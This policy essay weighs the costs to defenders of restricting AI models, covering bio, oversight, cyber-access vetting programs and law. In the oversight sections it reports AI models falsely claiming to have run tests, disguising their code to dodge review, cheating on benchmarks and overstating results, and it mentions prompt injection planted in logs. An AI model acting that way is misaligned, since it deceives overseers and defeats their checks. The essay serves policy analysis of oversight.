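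The same arithmetic can favor defenders. Mulligan's estimate of the loss from delayed COVID-19 vaccines works out to more than $5 billion a day for the United States alone. If a filter delayed a vaccine by one day in a similar pandemic, the loss would equal the cost of refusals for about 2,000 attackers. Natural epidemics will also keep occurring whether or not anyone makes a biological weapon, so the need for vaccines is much more certain than an attack.

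The value of a filter depends as much on who the attackers are as on how many there are. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026), former US defense official Andy Weber says that only trusted researchers should have access to AI tools capable of this level of biology. He wants to keep the tools from scientists in Russia, China and North Korea, which he says continue to develop banned weapons. Those governments have their own laboratories and can use open models, so a filter may only slow them. It is likely to make more difference to an individual or small group without expert help.

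Some defenses would work however an attacker uses AI. Esvelt recommends early detection, good protective equipment for essential workers, and ultraviolet light that kills germs in indoor air. None of these requires the restricted virology skills, and all can be in place before anyone knows which virus will spread. A government that restricts biological AI and also pays for these defenses can reduce the target risk and make up for some of the lost medical research. These defenses can't replace a vaccine, though, because people can't wear masks forever.

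The case for restricting general access is therefore stronger in virology than in most cyber defense. It is much weaker for outbreak detection, where attackers gain little, and for known vaccine laboratories, which a developer can check in advance. It also changes when an epidemic begins, because each day of delay then does far more harm than before.

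## Tools for overseeing AI systems

Vaccine laboratories can do much of their work without the newest AI models. People who oversee AI systems may find this harder, because the systems they have to check keep improving. One argument against slowing AI is therefore that it also slows the tools for keeping AI under control. The argument has four premises:

1. People will need help from AI to supervise advanced AI.
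2. That help must come from models nearly as capable as the ones they supervise.
3. Restrictions delay those models or keep them from the people who do the supervising.
4. The delay costs more safety than it buys.

The argument depends on all four claims. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts something close to the first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he expects AI systems to be "among our best tools for defending against AI that's built carelessly", but the essay is a plea to slow down.

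The premise about delay is clearly true of a pause in training, since nobody can use a model that doesn't exist. It is only partly true of limits on release or use, because a developer's own safety staff can still work with a model the company withholds, although university researchers can't.

### Whether people need AI's help

Hugging Face relied on AI to reconstruct its July 2026 break-in quickly, and developers use AI similarly to test their own models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 includes automated audits of the model's behavior and automated monitoring of its internal activity. Staff also used Mythos 5 to translate safety tests into other languages and make a testing system more robust. Reading a model's reasoning without AI help may be getting harder, since Anthropic found Mythos 5's written reasoning denser and more difficult to interpret than that of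 earlier models.

People can still do some of this work better than AI. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers described a model they had trained to pursue a hidden goal. They challenged four teams to find the goal. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, failed. In July 2025, Anthropic reported giving the same problem to an AI agent, which solved it in 13% of attempts. Combining the findings of many attempts raised the success rate to 42%. Four teams are too few for a precise comparison, but AI's main advantage here seems to be that it can easily repeat an investigation. The failure of the team without weights also suggests that a ban on publishing weights could hinder outside oversight, even with good AI tools.

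AI has done better on a research problem with a clear score. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic asked how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments. People may one day face a similar problem when training systems that know more than they do. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than the weaker model, and a score of 1 meant it did as well as if it had been trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in a week. A team of agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five more days.

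The winning method did not significantly improve a full-size Claude model, and some agents tried to get a high score by cheating. The experiment is still good evidence that AI can speed up safety research. But it counts against the claim that overseers must be nearly as capable as the systems they supervise, because its purpose was to make weak supervisors good enough.

### Whether the overseer must be nearly as strong

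*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tested this claim by having weaker models supervise stronger ones in four games. When the overseer was 400 Elo points weaker, a gap at which a chess player would expect to score about 9%, it succeeded in 51.7% of debates. It succeeded in only 13.5% of games that involved spotting a deceptive player, 10% of those that involved finding hidden flaws in code, and 9.4% of simulated conflicts. These percentages come from games and don't carry over to real oversight, but they suggest that the strength an overseer needs depends heavily on the task.

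Checking what a model did can be much easier than doing it. A fairly simple program can detect that a model has connected to a forbidden server, even if the program couldn't have planned the connection. Hugging Face needed only GLM 5.2, which was weaker than the leading closed models, to trace what OpenAI's models had done. *Structured Access for Third Party Research*, which predates these models, found that many evaluations required only the ability to send a model questions and read its answers. It also found that researchers had dropped some projects because the work required studying behavior that only the most capable systems show. A weaker model can't replace the strong one in those projects because the strong one is what the researchers are studying.

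A strong overseer may also be untrustworthy. Anthropic describes cases in which Mythos 5 falsely claimed to have tested work end to end, reported a security problem based on a test it hadn't run, and tried to pass off its code as a person's to avoid a second review. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) notes that OpenAI admits in its system card that the model sometimes cheats. An overseer with these habits could be worse than none if people relied on its reports.

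Weaker models aren't necessarily more honest. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 behaved about as well as the weaker Opus 4.8, though slightly worse than Mythos Preview. But greater ability evidently doesn't make models more honest, so waiting for a stronger overseer won't solve the problem of trust.

### How much the strongest models add to research

Evidence from general AI research helps show what safety researchers would lose without the newest models. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had models compete to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The starting method took 3,290 steps and the best human method took 2,600. Fable 5 got down to 2,726, closing 81.7% of the gap between the two. Opus 5 closed 53.6% and the open-weight Kimi K3 closed 52.2%. On this task, losing access to Fable 5 would therefore have set a researcher back considerably, but using Kimi K3 instead of Opus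 5 would have made almost no difference. None of the models produced a fundamentally new method.

Models do much worse when they have to invent something. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported on an experiment in which two models tried to match a recent human-designed training method they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human-designed method's gain and Fable 5 only 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results.

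An earlier test, described in Clark's *ImportAI 449*, had a similar problem. AI agents had to turn partly trained models into useful assistants, and some cheated by training on the test questions. The best agent, running Opus 4.6, scored 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for human teams at the companies that had built the models. Progress has been quick, though. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol later did this kind of training on its own for a smaller OpenAI model.

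These results concern capabilities, and safety research could be easier or harder to automate. If it mostly needs many careful experiments with known methods, the strongest models already help a lot, and losing them would slow the work. If it needs new ideas, losing them would matter little for now, because human researchers will have to supply most of those ideas. A model able to invent safety methods could probably also invent ways to make AI more capable, which weakens the case for building better models sooner to help with safety.

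### What a delay costs and buys

A pause in training slows both the AI systems that people need to oversee and the tools for overseeing them. The benefit of a pause depends on how much safety work people finish before a dangerous system arrives. As with software repairs, the length of a delay alone is a poor measure of its benefit.

In an example with invented numbers, a team with the strongest models completes three units of safety work a month, and a dangerous system is 12 months away.

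| Policy | Safety work per month | Months until the dangerous system | Total safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 3 | 12 | 36 |
| Pause, and weaker tools help almost as much | 2.5 | 18 | 45 |
| Pause, and weaker tools help much less | 1.5 | 18 | 27 |
| Pause that rivals ignore | 2.5 | 12 | 30 |
| Limit on capability research alone | 3 | 18 | 54 |

A pause reduces total safety work if it cuts monthly safety output by a larger fraction than the delay divided by the new total time. For a six-month delay that extends the total to 18 months, that threshold is one-third. The argument against slowing AI is strongest when rivals keep going, because safety researchers then lose tools without gaining time, and weakest when a rule slows capability research but lets safety researchers keep their tools.

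The table treats every month as equally valuable, which Amodei disputes. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to deceive people or act on their own, so studying their risks would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. Amodei considers current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger. If he is right, the models that safety researchers need to study already exist, and an extra month is worth more now than it was in 2023.

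People can also use a delay to do safety work themselves. In late November, Anthropic announced that it had postponed the first stage of training its next model from November until at least January. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 staff are moving to safety work. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the delay helped the company find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Anthropic's existing models found many of them, so this defensive work did not have to wait for the next model. However, security fixes are easier to count than progress in alignment, and the company hasn't shown that the extra weeks produced much of the latter.

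### Fable 5's hidden limits

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it disclosed in the system card that the model would limit its help with "frontier LLM development". This covered chip design, training across many machines, and the systems that run a model's first and largest stage of training. Anthropic said it worried that Fable 5 would speed up other developers whose models posed similar risks and might have weaker safeguards.

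Unlike the switches to Opus 4.8 on biology and cybersecurity, the limits on model development were invisible to users, who would get a worse answer without knowing it. According to the original card, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Anthropic could alter the user's prompt, adjust some of the model's parameters or use steering vectors, which push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction.

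Anthropic estimated that the hidden limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Data Science Dojo adds that this traffic was concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. Anthropic's separate figure of fewer than 5% of sessions covered the visible switches to Opus 4.8, not the hidden limits.

That average could hide a large effect on a few users. If 0.1% of organizations sent 0.1% of the traffic and received all the weakened answers, the limits would have affected 30% of their traffic. Big AI companies probably send more than their share of traffic, which would lower the percentage.

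Researchers objected within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, called the policy "appalling" and saw it as evidence that Anthropic was "anti-safety". *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* (Understanding AI) reports that other critics worried academics could no longer measure the model's abilities or use it for public-interest research.

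The worry about measurement is the most serious for oversight. An outside evaluator who tested whether Fable 5 could speed up AI development might have received answers deliberately weakened by a safeguard and underestimated the model's capability. The evaluator would then have missed some of the dangerous progress that the safeguard was meant to slow.

On June 10 Anthropic told Fortune, "We made the wrong tradeoff", apologized, and promised to make the limits visible. Under the revised card of June 11, restricted requests go to an Opus model and the user sees a notice, while software that calls the model directly may instead get a refusal with a reason. Researchers can now see which results to discard. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives, and the revised card doesn't give a new traffic figure, so the visible limits may affect more than 0.03% of traffic. The hidden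 limits lasted about two days and probably did little direct damage to research. Lambert welcomed the quick change but thought it did not fully restore trust.

Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI raised a different objection, which visibility doesn't resolve. Anthropic was letting its own staff use its best model for frontier research while stopping others. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Howard argued that a company that wants a slowdown and has the best model should make sure it can't use that model for frontier research itself. Howard opposes a slowdown, but his point is fair. A rule that binds only outsiders does little to slow the leading developer, and it may deprive outside safety researchers of a tool.

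### Whether safety research can be kept separate

Anthropic says its limits are narrow and should not affect most AI research. But the limits are based on a request's topic, and some safety work involves the same topics as restricted work. For example, removing dangerous pathogen data before training means working on the systems that prepare training data, so a researcher asking for help with this could look like one building a rival model.

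Safety methods can also make models more capable. Researchers developed training from human feedback partly to make AI do what people want, and the method then helped turn language models into commercially successful chatbots. Gains in capability can also be mistaken for gains in safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that scores on many safety tests rise with a model's general ability, so a developer can raise them merely by building a more capable model.

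Testing a finished model for hidden goals or fixing security flaws in a company's servers does not by itself make the next model more capable, although a developer can use the test results to train a more useful product. A rule could therefore protect testing, monitoring and security work fairly safely, but new training methods would need case-by-case judgment.

*Article VIII* of a draft treaty, published by the campaign behind the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would restrict improvements to the methods for creating frontier models if they make models more capable or AI more efficient. The restriction would apply regardless of a project's purpose, which would make it harder to evade than a rule about intentions. But it could also restrict a training method that makes AI monitors better or cheaper to run.

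### How pacing proposals treat safety work

"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from July 2026, avoids the problem because it doesn't yet propose any limits, and so has no exemption for safety work. When Zvi Mowshowitz wrote *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 AI company employees had signed it. They wanted an option to "buy time to address emerging risks, develop security measures, and strengthen oversight," and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. Mowshowitz, who supports the letter, stresses that it calls for preparation and not for a slowdown now.

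Amodei's November plan would impose a waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, on each frontier model with significantly greater capabilities. During that time, developers could not use the model "to enhance the capabilities of future frontier AI models". An agency could extend the wait substantially. Because the restriction applies only to capability research, developers could still use the model for safety research without a formal exemption.

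Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, which partly answers Howard's complaint. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that safety and security staff can use the new model during the wait. This resembles the last row of the table, where capability research slows and safety researchers keep their tools. The evaluation nonprofit METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, so withholding that help could slow the improvement. But developers could keep using older models for capability research, so the effect would probably be much smaller.

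The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He assumes that six more generations of models would take AI beyond human control. Six 14-day waits would then gain 84 days, even if all progress stopped during each one. Waits of 60 to 90 days would gain 360 to 540 days, which reaches the lower part of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September. Häggström would rather Anthropic stopped altogether, whatever its competitors do.

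Other parts of Amodei's plan could also restrict safety research. In Parekh's summary, mandatory testing would come with the power to block a model's release or training, and developers could not train or deploy models whose safety had not kept up with their capabilities. If "deploy" includes use inside the company, safety staff could lose access to a model when they most needed to examine it. A regulator could avoid this by letting a small team study the model on isolated computers, but even this exception adds risk if the danger is that someone will steal the model or that it will escape.

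An exemption based on purpose is also easy to abuse. The International Center for Future Generations, a think tank, warns in *We have no Science of safe AI* that companies already engage in "safety-washing", presenting capability gains as safety progress. During a 90-day wait, a developer could label work on instruction-following as alignment, then use the results to train a more capable successor. A safety team could also have the new model write faster experimental software, which the capability team would start using by the end of the wait.

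The developer would have a strong commercial reason to interpret the exemption broadly. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself and points out that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. Amodei's plan includes embedded evaluators, outsiders with the same access as employees, who could help by checking a sample of the work that a company labels as safety research and where the results go. A rule might let safety staff use a new model at once but keep the code and training data it produces out of capability projects until the wait is over. This would delay some useful safety improvements to the next model but would not affect testing or monitoring.

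## Giving defenders access that attackers lack

Differential access means giving vetted defenders stronger capabilities than the general public gets, or giving them capabilities earlier. One form is letting safety staff use a new model before capability researchers can, and Project Glasswing is another. Such a scheme looks like a risk-superior move because it gives the model to defenders but not to attackers.

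Differential access stops some attackers who could use the model if it were released to everyone, but it also excludes defenders whom the developer hasn't vetted. If the alternative is to withhold the model from everyone, differential access helps defenders but gives impostors and thieves a way in.

Under the second comparison, a program can still reduce harm if some attackers gain access. Suppose, as before, that there are 100 attacks and defenses stop 90% of them, so 10 succeed. If a program helps defenses stop 91%, 9 succeed. Leaks would cancel that gain if they increased the number of attacks by about 11%, or by less if the attackers who gained access did unusually severe damage.

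### Three degrees of access

| Approach | When it fits | How defenders get the capability |
|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Attackers gain little, or open-weight models can already do the same | Anyone can use it, and the developer may add discounts or training |
| Manage access | The capability would help attackers, but many defenders need it | Defenders apply, prove who they are and accept monitoring |
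| Deny by default | The capability could give an attacker abilities close to a state's | The developer picks a few organizations, or a government uses the model on others' behalf |

A developer can treat each capability of the same model differently, as Anthropic does with patching code and writing exploits.

The choice also depends on the defender. The best candidates, such as large cloud providers, can handle a strong model securely and protect many other people. A water utility with one technician also protects many people, but it may not be able to keep the model safe. Stronger models require more careful users, so the utility becomes a lower priority for access as models improve, even though its attackers are improving too. Someone else could run the model instead. For example, a government could keep a dangerous model to itself and use it to test the utility's systems.

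### How the programs work

Verification matters because the ordinary models refuse so much cyber work. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), safeguards on the company's generally available models "block most cyber work". Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes high refusal rates across the leading models.

OpenAI started a program called Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Verified users met fewer obstacles, but OpenAI still prohibited stealing data, making malware and testing systems without permission. The program's successor, Daybreak, has had two tiers since August. Daybreak Blue offers general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol without the separate filters that screen security requests, and Daybreak Red offers models trained for security work, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber.

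OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models complete advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its usual safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Removing filters for Blue access made almost no difference because the model itself still refused. The test covers offensive techniques, so the low score isn't evidence that Blue fails at the code review and incident response it is meant for.

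Applicants to Daybreak describe their organization and intended use, verify their identity and make legal attestations. OpenAI then monitors what they do. By early September, OpenAI had approved 2,000 organizations and workspaces, with thousands of users, according to its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). Soon afterward, it promised Blue access at half the usual price to every verified US government entity.

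Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program also starts with identity. An individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while an organization gives its legal name, address and registration number. Applicants describe their security work and accept the terms. The higher tiers ask for more:

| Tier | Evidence of security work | Security controls | User limit | Target for a decision |
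|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | A description | Multi-factor login, access keys replaced weekly | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Proof, such as testers' certifications or credit for finding a published flaw | Also background checks and company-controlled devices | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authority to test critical systems, and a list of tasks the tier below doesn't allow | Also single sign-on and malware protection | 25 | None |

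Once Anthropic approves an organization, an administrator usually has to assign access to particular staff. Approval loosens only the cyber safeguards, so the biology filters stay on. No tier permits extortion, denial-of-service attacks or the mass destruction of data. Anthropic normally keeps users' data to look for misuse, and it can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees a violation.

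Anthropic has not published an enrollment figure for this program. Project Glasswing, whose members are moving to Specialized Access, had more than 200 member companies and governments by June. Most joined in a single expansion of roughly 150 organizations in 15 countries, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing*.

Enrollment is a poor measure of protection because an approved organization may not fix any vulnerabilities. In October, Anthropic (2026) conceded that despite Glasswing's many discoveries, "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

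### Organizations that can't absorb the help

Murphy and Stone expect cheaper attacks to expose trailing-edge organizations. Many of these organizations could neglect security while skilled criminals were scarce and chose more profitable targets. Murphy and Stone cite a UK survey in which only 40% of businesses had two-factor authentication and only 19% had given staff any security training in the previous year.

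The same survey shows how a vetting program's rules against leakage can also keep out the organizations that most need help. Defense Access requires multi-factor login, which about three in five of those businesses would have to add before joining. From December 15, 2026, they will also need a phishing-resistant form. The requirement is sensible, since an approved account is worth stealing, and a second login step might protect a small company more than the AI model would.

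Developers are trying to reach these organizations through intermediaries. In OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network*, security companies build the models into their own products or operate them for customers, who receive only the results. Customers don't need an AI specialist, but someone still has to pay for the service and install the repairs.

OpenAI has also committed $1 billion to defenders with few resources, including water utilities, community banks and local governments. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* points out that this consists of credits, access and training, not cash. If the roughly 50,000 community water systems in the United States shared all of it equally, each would get about $20,000 worth, roughly what Anthropic spent searching OpenBSD. Credits can't pay a technician's salary, and many utilities run software that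 only the vendor can change. OpenAI also hopes the credits will be used within six months, which is quick for an organization that has never used such tools.

Direct help suits these organizations better. OpenAI is starting a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which supports thousands of public bodies, to combine access with guided training and hands-on help. Anthropic's new Critical Infrastructure Defense Program includes on-site engineers. In *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, Todd connects slow repairs with a shortage of people. Both efforts address that shortage, though sending engineers to thousands of utilities would be much harder than approving thousands of accounts.

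### Defenders abroad

American organizations have often received access first. When the US government relaxed its June export order, more than 100 "trusted" American organizations were allowed to resume using Claude Mythos 5 before anyone else, according to The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026). Anthropic still works with the US government to review every application for Specialized Access. OpenAI's $1 billion program also starts in the United States, with partner countries to follow.

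In September, OpenAI opened Daybreak to Ukraine to protect civilian infrastructure. *'Ukraine is already on the front line'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the country's computer emergency team handled nearly 6,000 incidents in 2025. A vetting program can evidently extend to a foreign country at war, but that access lasts only as long as the company and its government agree to it.

Woodward and Rogoyski note that allied users who lost access in June had no contractual remedy. They recommend that governments negotiate guarantees of access and pool computing power with their neighbors. A guarantee could at least give users notice and time to switch models. It would probably not stop a government from cutting off access if it considered the model an immediate threat to its own security.

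### When the attack comes before the application

An organization that applies during an attack may get access too late. Defense Access has a two-day target, but customers who use Mythos through a cloud provider wait about five more business days after approval. The attack on Hugging Face lasted four days, so a cloud customer that applied on the first day of a similar attack would probably still be waiting for Mythos when it ended.

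Hiring an outside security firm doesn't necessarily avoid the delay. The firm's own approval covers work on its own systems. It needs a second approval to use the program for clients, which takes about a week. A hospital could avoid this delay by asking about this second approval when it chooses an incident-response firm, instead of during a break-in.

After attacks on US water systems, OpenAI made an ad hoc offer of up to $1 million in credits, along with access and technical help, to the affected states and utilities. OpenAI says teams used this support to review code, develop patches and confirm repairs while the water kept running. It doesn't say how soon after the attacks it made the offer, so the case is better evidence that emergency access can be useful than that it can be fast.

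Anthropic already lets applicants for a higher tier use a lower one they qualify for during the review, which could shorten the wait for access. A developer could similarly give a registered hospital or utility a few days of closely monitored access while checking the rest of the application. Vetting in advance would still be safer, because an attacker could fake an emergency to exploit the faster process.

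### Impostors and stolen accounts

OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that its checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse." Neither company appears to have published how many impostors it has approved or how many approved accounts thieves have taken over.

An example with invented numbers shows why both identity checks and account security matter. Suppose 2,000 genuine organizations and 100 impostors apply, and the checks catch all but five of the impostors. If each genuine organization has ten users and one account in 1,000 is stolen each year, thieves gain 20 accounts a year, four times the number of impostors admitted. Once identity checks are reasonably good, protecting accounts can therefore prevent more leakage than stricter checks. This supports OpenAI's rule, in force since September 1, that individual Daybreak users must have hardware security keys.

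A legitimate company can also hire an impostor. In 2025 a US court sentenced an Arizona woman who had helped North Korean workers use stolen identities to get remote jobs at more than 300 companies. If one of these companies had approved access, the worker might get it too. Red Team Access requires background checks, but a check on a stolen identity may find nothing wrong.

The damage a stolen account can do depends on its tier. In one of OpenAI's published examples, GPT-5.6-Cyber agreed to provide a tool that bypasses a Mac's password protections and decrypts browser cookies, which can let a thief into someone's accounts. GPT-5.6 Sol refused, with or without Blue access, so a stolen Red account could be much more dangerous than a stolen Blue one. Still, a developer can close a stolen account of either kind, which isn't possible with model weights once they are published.

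Vetting people also does not control how the model behaves. OpenAI warns that running models with fewer safeguards creates risks from misalignment as well as misuse, and it advises customers to isolate these models from sensitive systems and the open internet. The intrusion at Hugging Face began with models that their developer was running internally with fewer safeguards.

### Keeping an open-weight model in reserve

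Defenders can prepare for refusals, delays and canceled access by keeping an open-weight model on their own hardware, as Hugging Face advised after its break-in. Even a foreign hospital that no American company has vetted can do this.

Hardware is a serious obstacle. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so even at four bits each, its weights alone need about 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a small hospital is likely to have. A smaller model might be good enough for reading logs, or a health department could run one large model for all the hospitals in its region.

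The defender should also test the model before relying on it, for example by checking whether it answers the necessary requests, whether it can reconstruct a past incident correctly and whether text planted by an attacker can mislead it. The last test matters because an intruder can write malicious instructions into the log that the defender asks the model to read. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that agents built on a DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as leading US models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their data, though newer models may do better.

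A reserve model limits how much defenders lose when an access program fails them, but it doesn't give them an advantage, because attackers can download it too. An organization that can afford both would do best to use the stronger closed model routinely and practice switching to the reserve.

### Making attacks do less harm

Governments can also reduce the damage from AI misuse without restricting who can use the model. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a chain from the development of a capability to its spread, its use, an initial harm and the wider impact. Restrictions act on development and spread, while adaptation takes the available AI as given and acts on the later steps.

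Their example is a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails that help steal an arms manufacturer's secrets. The company can make staff contact details harder to find, which they call avoidance. It can train staff to recognize fraudulent emails and let fewer people open sensitive files, which is defense. It can also put misleading documents on its servers so that stolen files are less useful, which is remedy.

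Bernardi and colleagues expect restrictions to become less practical as advanced AI gets cheaper to develop. The computing used to train GPT-3 in 2020 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. A rule aimed at a fixed level of capability would have to cover more and more small developers.

Adaptation is more plausibly risk-superior than differential access, and it requires no vetting. If a hospital can restore its records from an offline backup within a day, an attack does less harm, whether the attacker got a model through a leak or the hospital's defenders lost access to one through a mistaken restriction.

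The argument for these measures is stronger than the evidence for them. Bernardi and colleagues make no claim about the merits of the measures they list, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found little evidence for most such measures. Some, including AI-enhanced cyber defense, may also require the restricted models. Businesses that don't install free security updates are unlikely to pay for backup systems, so a government would probably have to fund or require them.

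### What the law requires

A US executive order of June 2, 2026, called for a "voluntary framework" that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but an analysis in Lawfare in October called the result a licensing system in practice. If a developer delays a model for testing, defenders and attackers both wait, unless some defenders get early access.

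In early December 2026, Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* compared the three main proposals in Congress. None is law, so none yet requires officials to weigh the loss of AI-based defenses. All three would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, while the FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. That power could affect defenders most, because an exemption can't give them access to a capability that no one has developed.

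Existing American law covers part of the problem. Under Circular A-4, federal agencies are supposed to consider countervailing risks when they analyze major regulations, but the circular doesn't cover a letter ordering one company to withdraw a model. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, officials must consider whether controls on an emerging technology would limit its spread abroad, which is similar to asking whether attackers have a substitute. They must also consider how the controls would affect the technology's development in the United States, but a control can leave development unharmed while depriving a hospital of protection.

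The European Union's AI Act puts strict requirements on "high-risk" systems, including AI safety components in water and electricity supply, but it treats some protective uses separately. Recital 55, which explains the law but does not create a rule by itself, excludes components "intended to be used solely for cybersecurity purposes" from the high-risk category. A tool that only watches a power company's network for intruders therefore avoids those requirements, but one that also controls the power supply may not.

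Two articles come closer to weighing lost protection. Article 7 requires the European Commission to consider the "magnitude and likelihood of benefit" from a use when deciding whether to add it to the high-risk list. Article 46 lets national authorities temporarily allow a high-risk system before it has completed the usual checks, for exceptional reasons such as protecting life and health or key infrastructure. In an urgent case, police or civil protection authorities can start using the system and request permission during or after the use, but they must stop and discard the results if permission is refused.

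The Act places a narrower duty on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. Article 55 requires them to assess and mitigate systemic risks that "may stem from the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of those models. Harm that a defender suffers because a model was withheld doesn't fit that wording.

### A countervailing-risk clause for AI

A legislature could borrow features of pesticide, chemical and export law to write a general duty. The draft below is for a law that lets an agency restrict AI models. The time limits in the draft are only suggestions.

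1. **Need.** Before restricting a model or capability, the agency shall state the harm it expects to prevent and what attackers could still do with other available tools.
2. **Lost defenses.** The agency shall use reasonably available evidence to identify the protective uses that the restriction would stop or delay, and whether defenders will have an adequate substitute when it takes effect.
3. **Exemptions.** The agency shall exempt a protective use if losing it would probably do more harm than the exemption would. A public body may apply for a group of defenders.
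4. **Conditions.** Exempt users shall secure their accounts, keep records and test only systems they have permission to test. If a court suspends a condition, the agency shall set a temporary replacement.
5. **Emergencies.** The agency may restrict a model first and publish its analysis within seven days. A defender registered in advance may use a restricted capability during an attack or epidemic and shall report that use within 15 working days.
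6. **Time limits.** An emergency restriction shall end after 90 days, and any other restriction or exemption after a year, unless the agency renews it on the basis of current evidence.
7. **Reporting and review.** Developers shall report how many verified defenders they refused, how long applications took and how much misuse they confirmed. An independent reviewer shall check the agency's analysis, including any secret evidence.

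Under this clause, the Commerce Department could still have acted on June 12, but it would have had to publish a comparison with other models by June 19, eleven days before it lifted the controls. Even if the department had concluded that the order was justified, defenders would have known which danger it believed outweighed their loss.

The main objection is that such duties can paralyze a regulator, as the asbestos ruling did. To avoid this, the draft requires only reasonably available evidence and lets the agency act first in an emergency. The agency doesn't have to test every substitute or prove that it chose the least burdensome rule. Companies could still sue over the analysis, so a legislature might tell courts to defer to an agency that had considered both risks.

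Developers could also exaggerate how much a limit weakens defenses to protect their sales. Counting the defenders who were refused access makes this harder, but developers supply the counts, so the reviewer would need access to a sample of the refusals.

Many defenders lose access when a company voluntarily withholds a model or tightens a filter, and the clause would not govern those decisions. A law that forced a company to release a model it considered dangerous would be hard to justify. The reporting duty could still apply to large developers, since disclosing how many hospitals or security teams they turned away would not require them to give those groups access.
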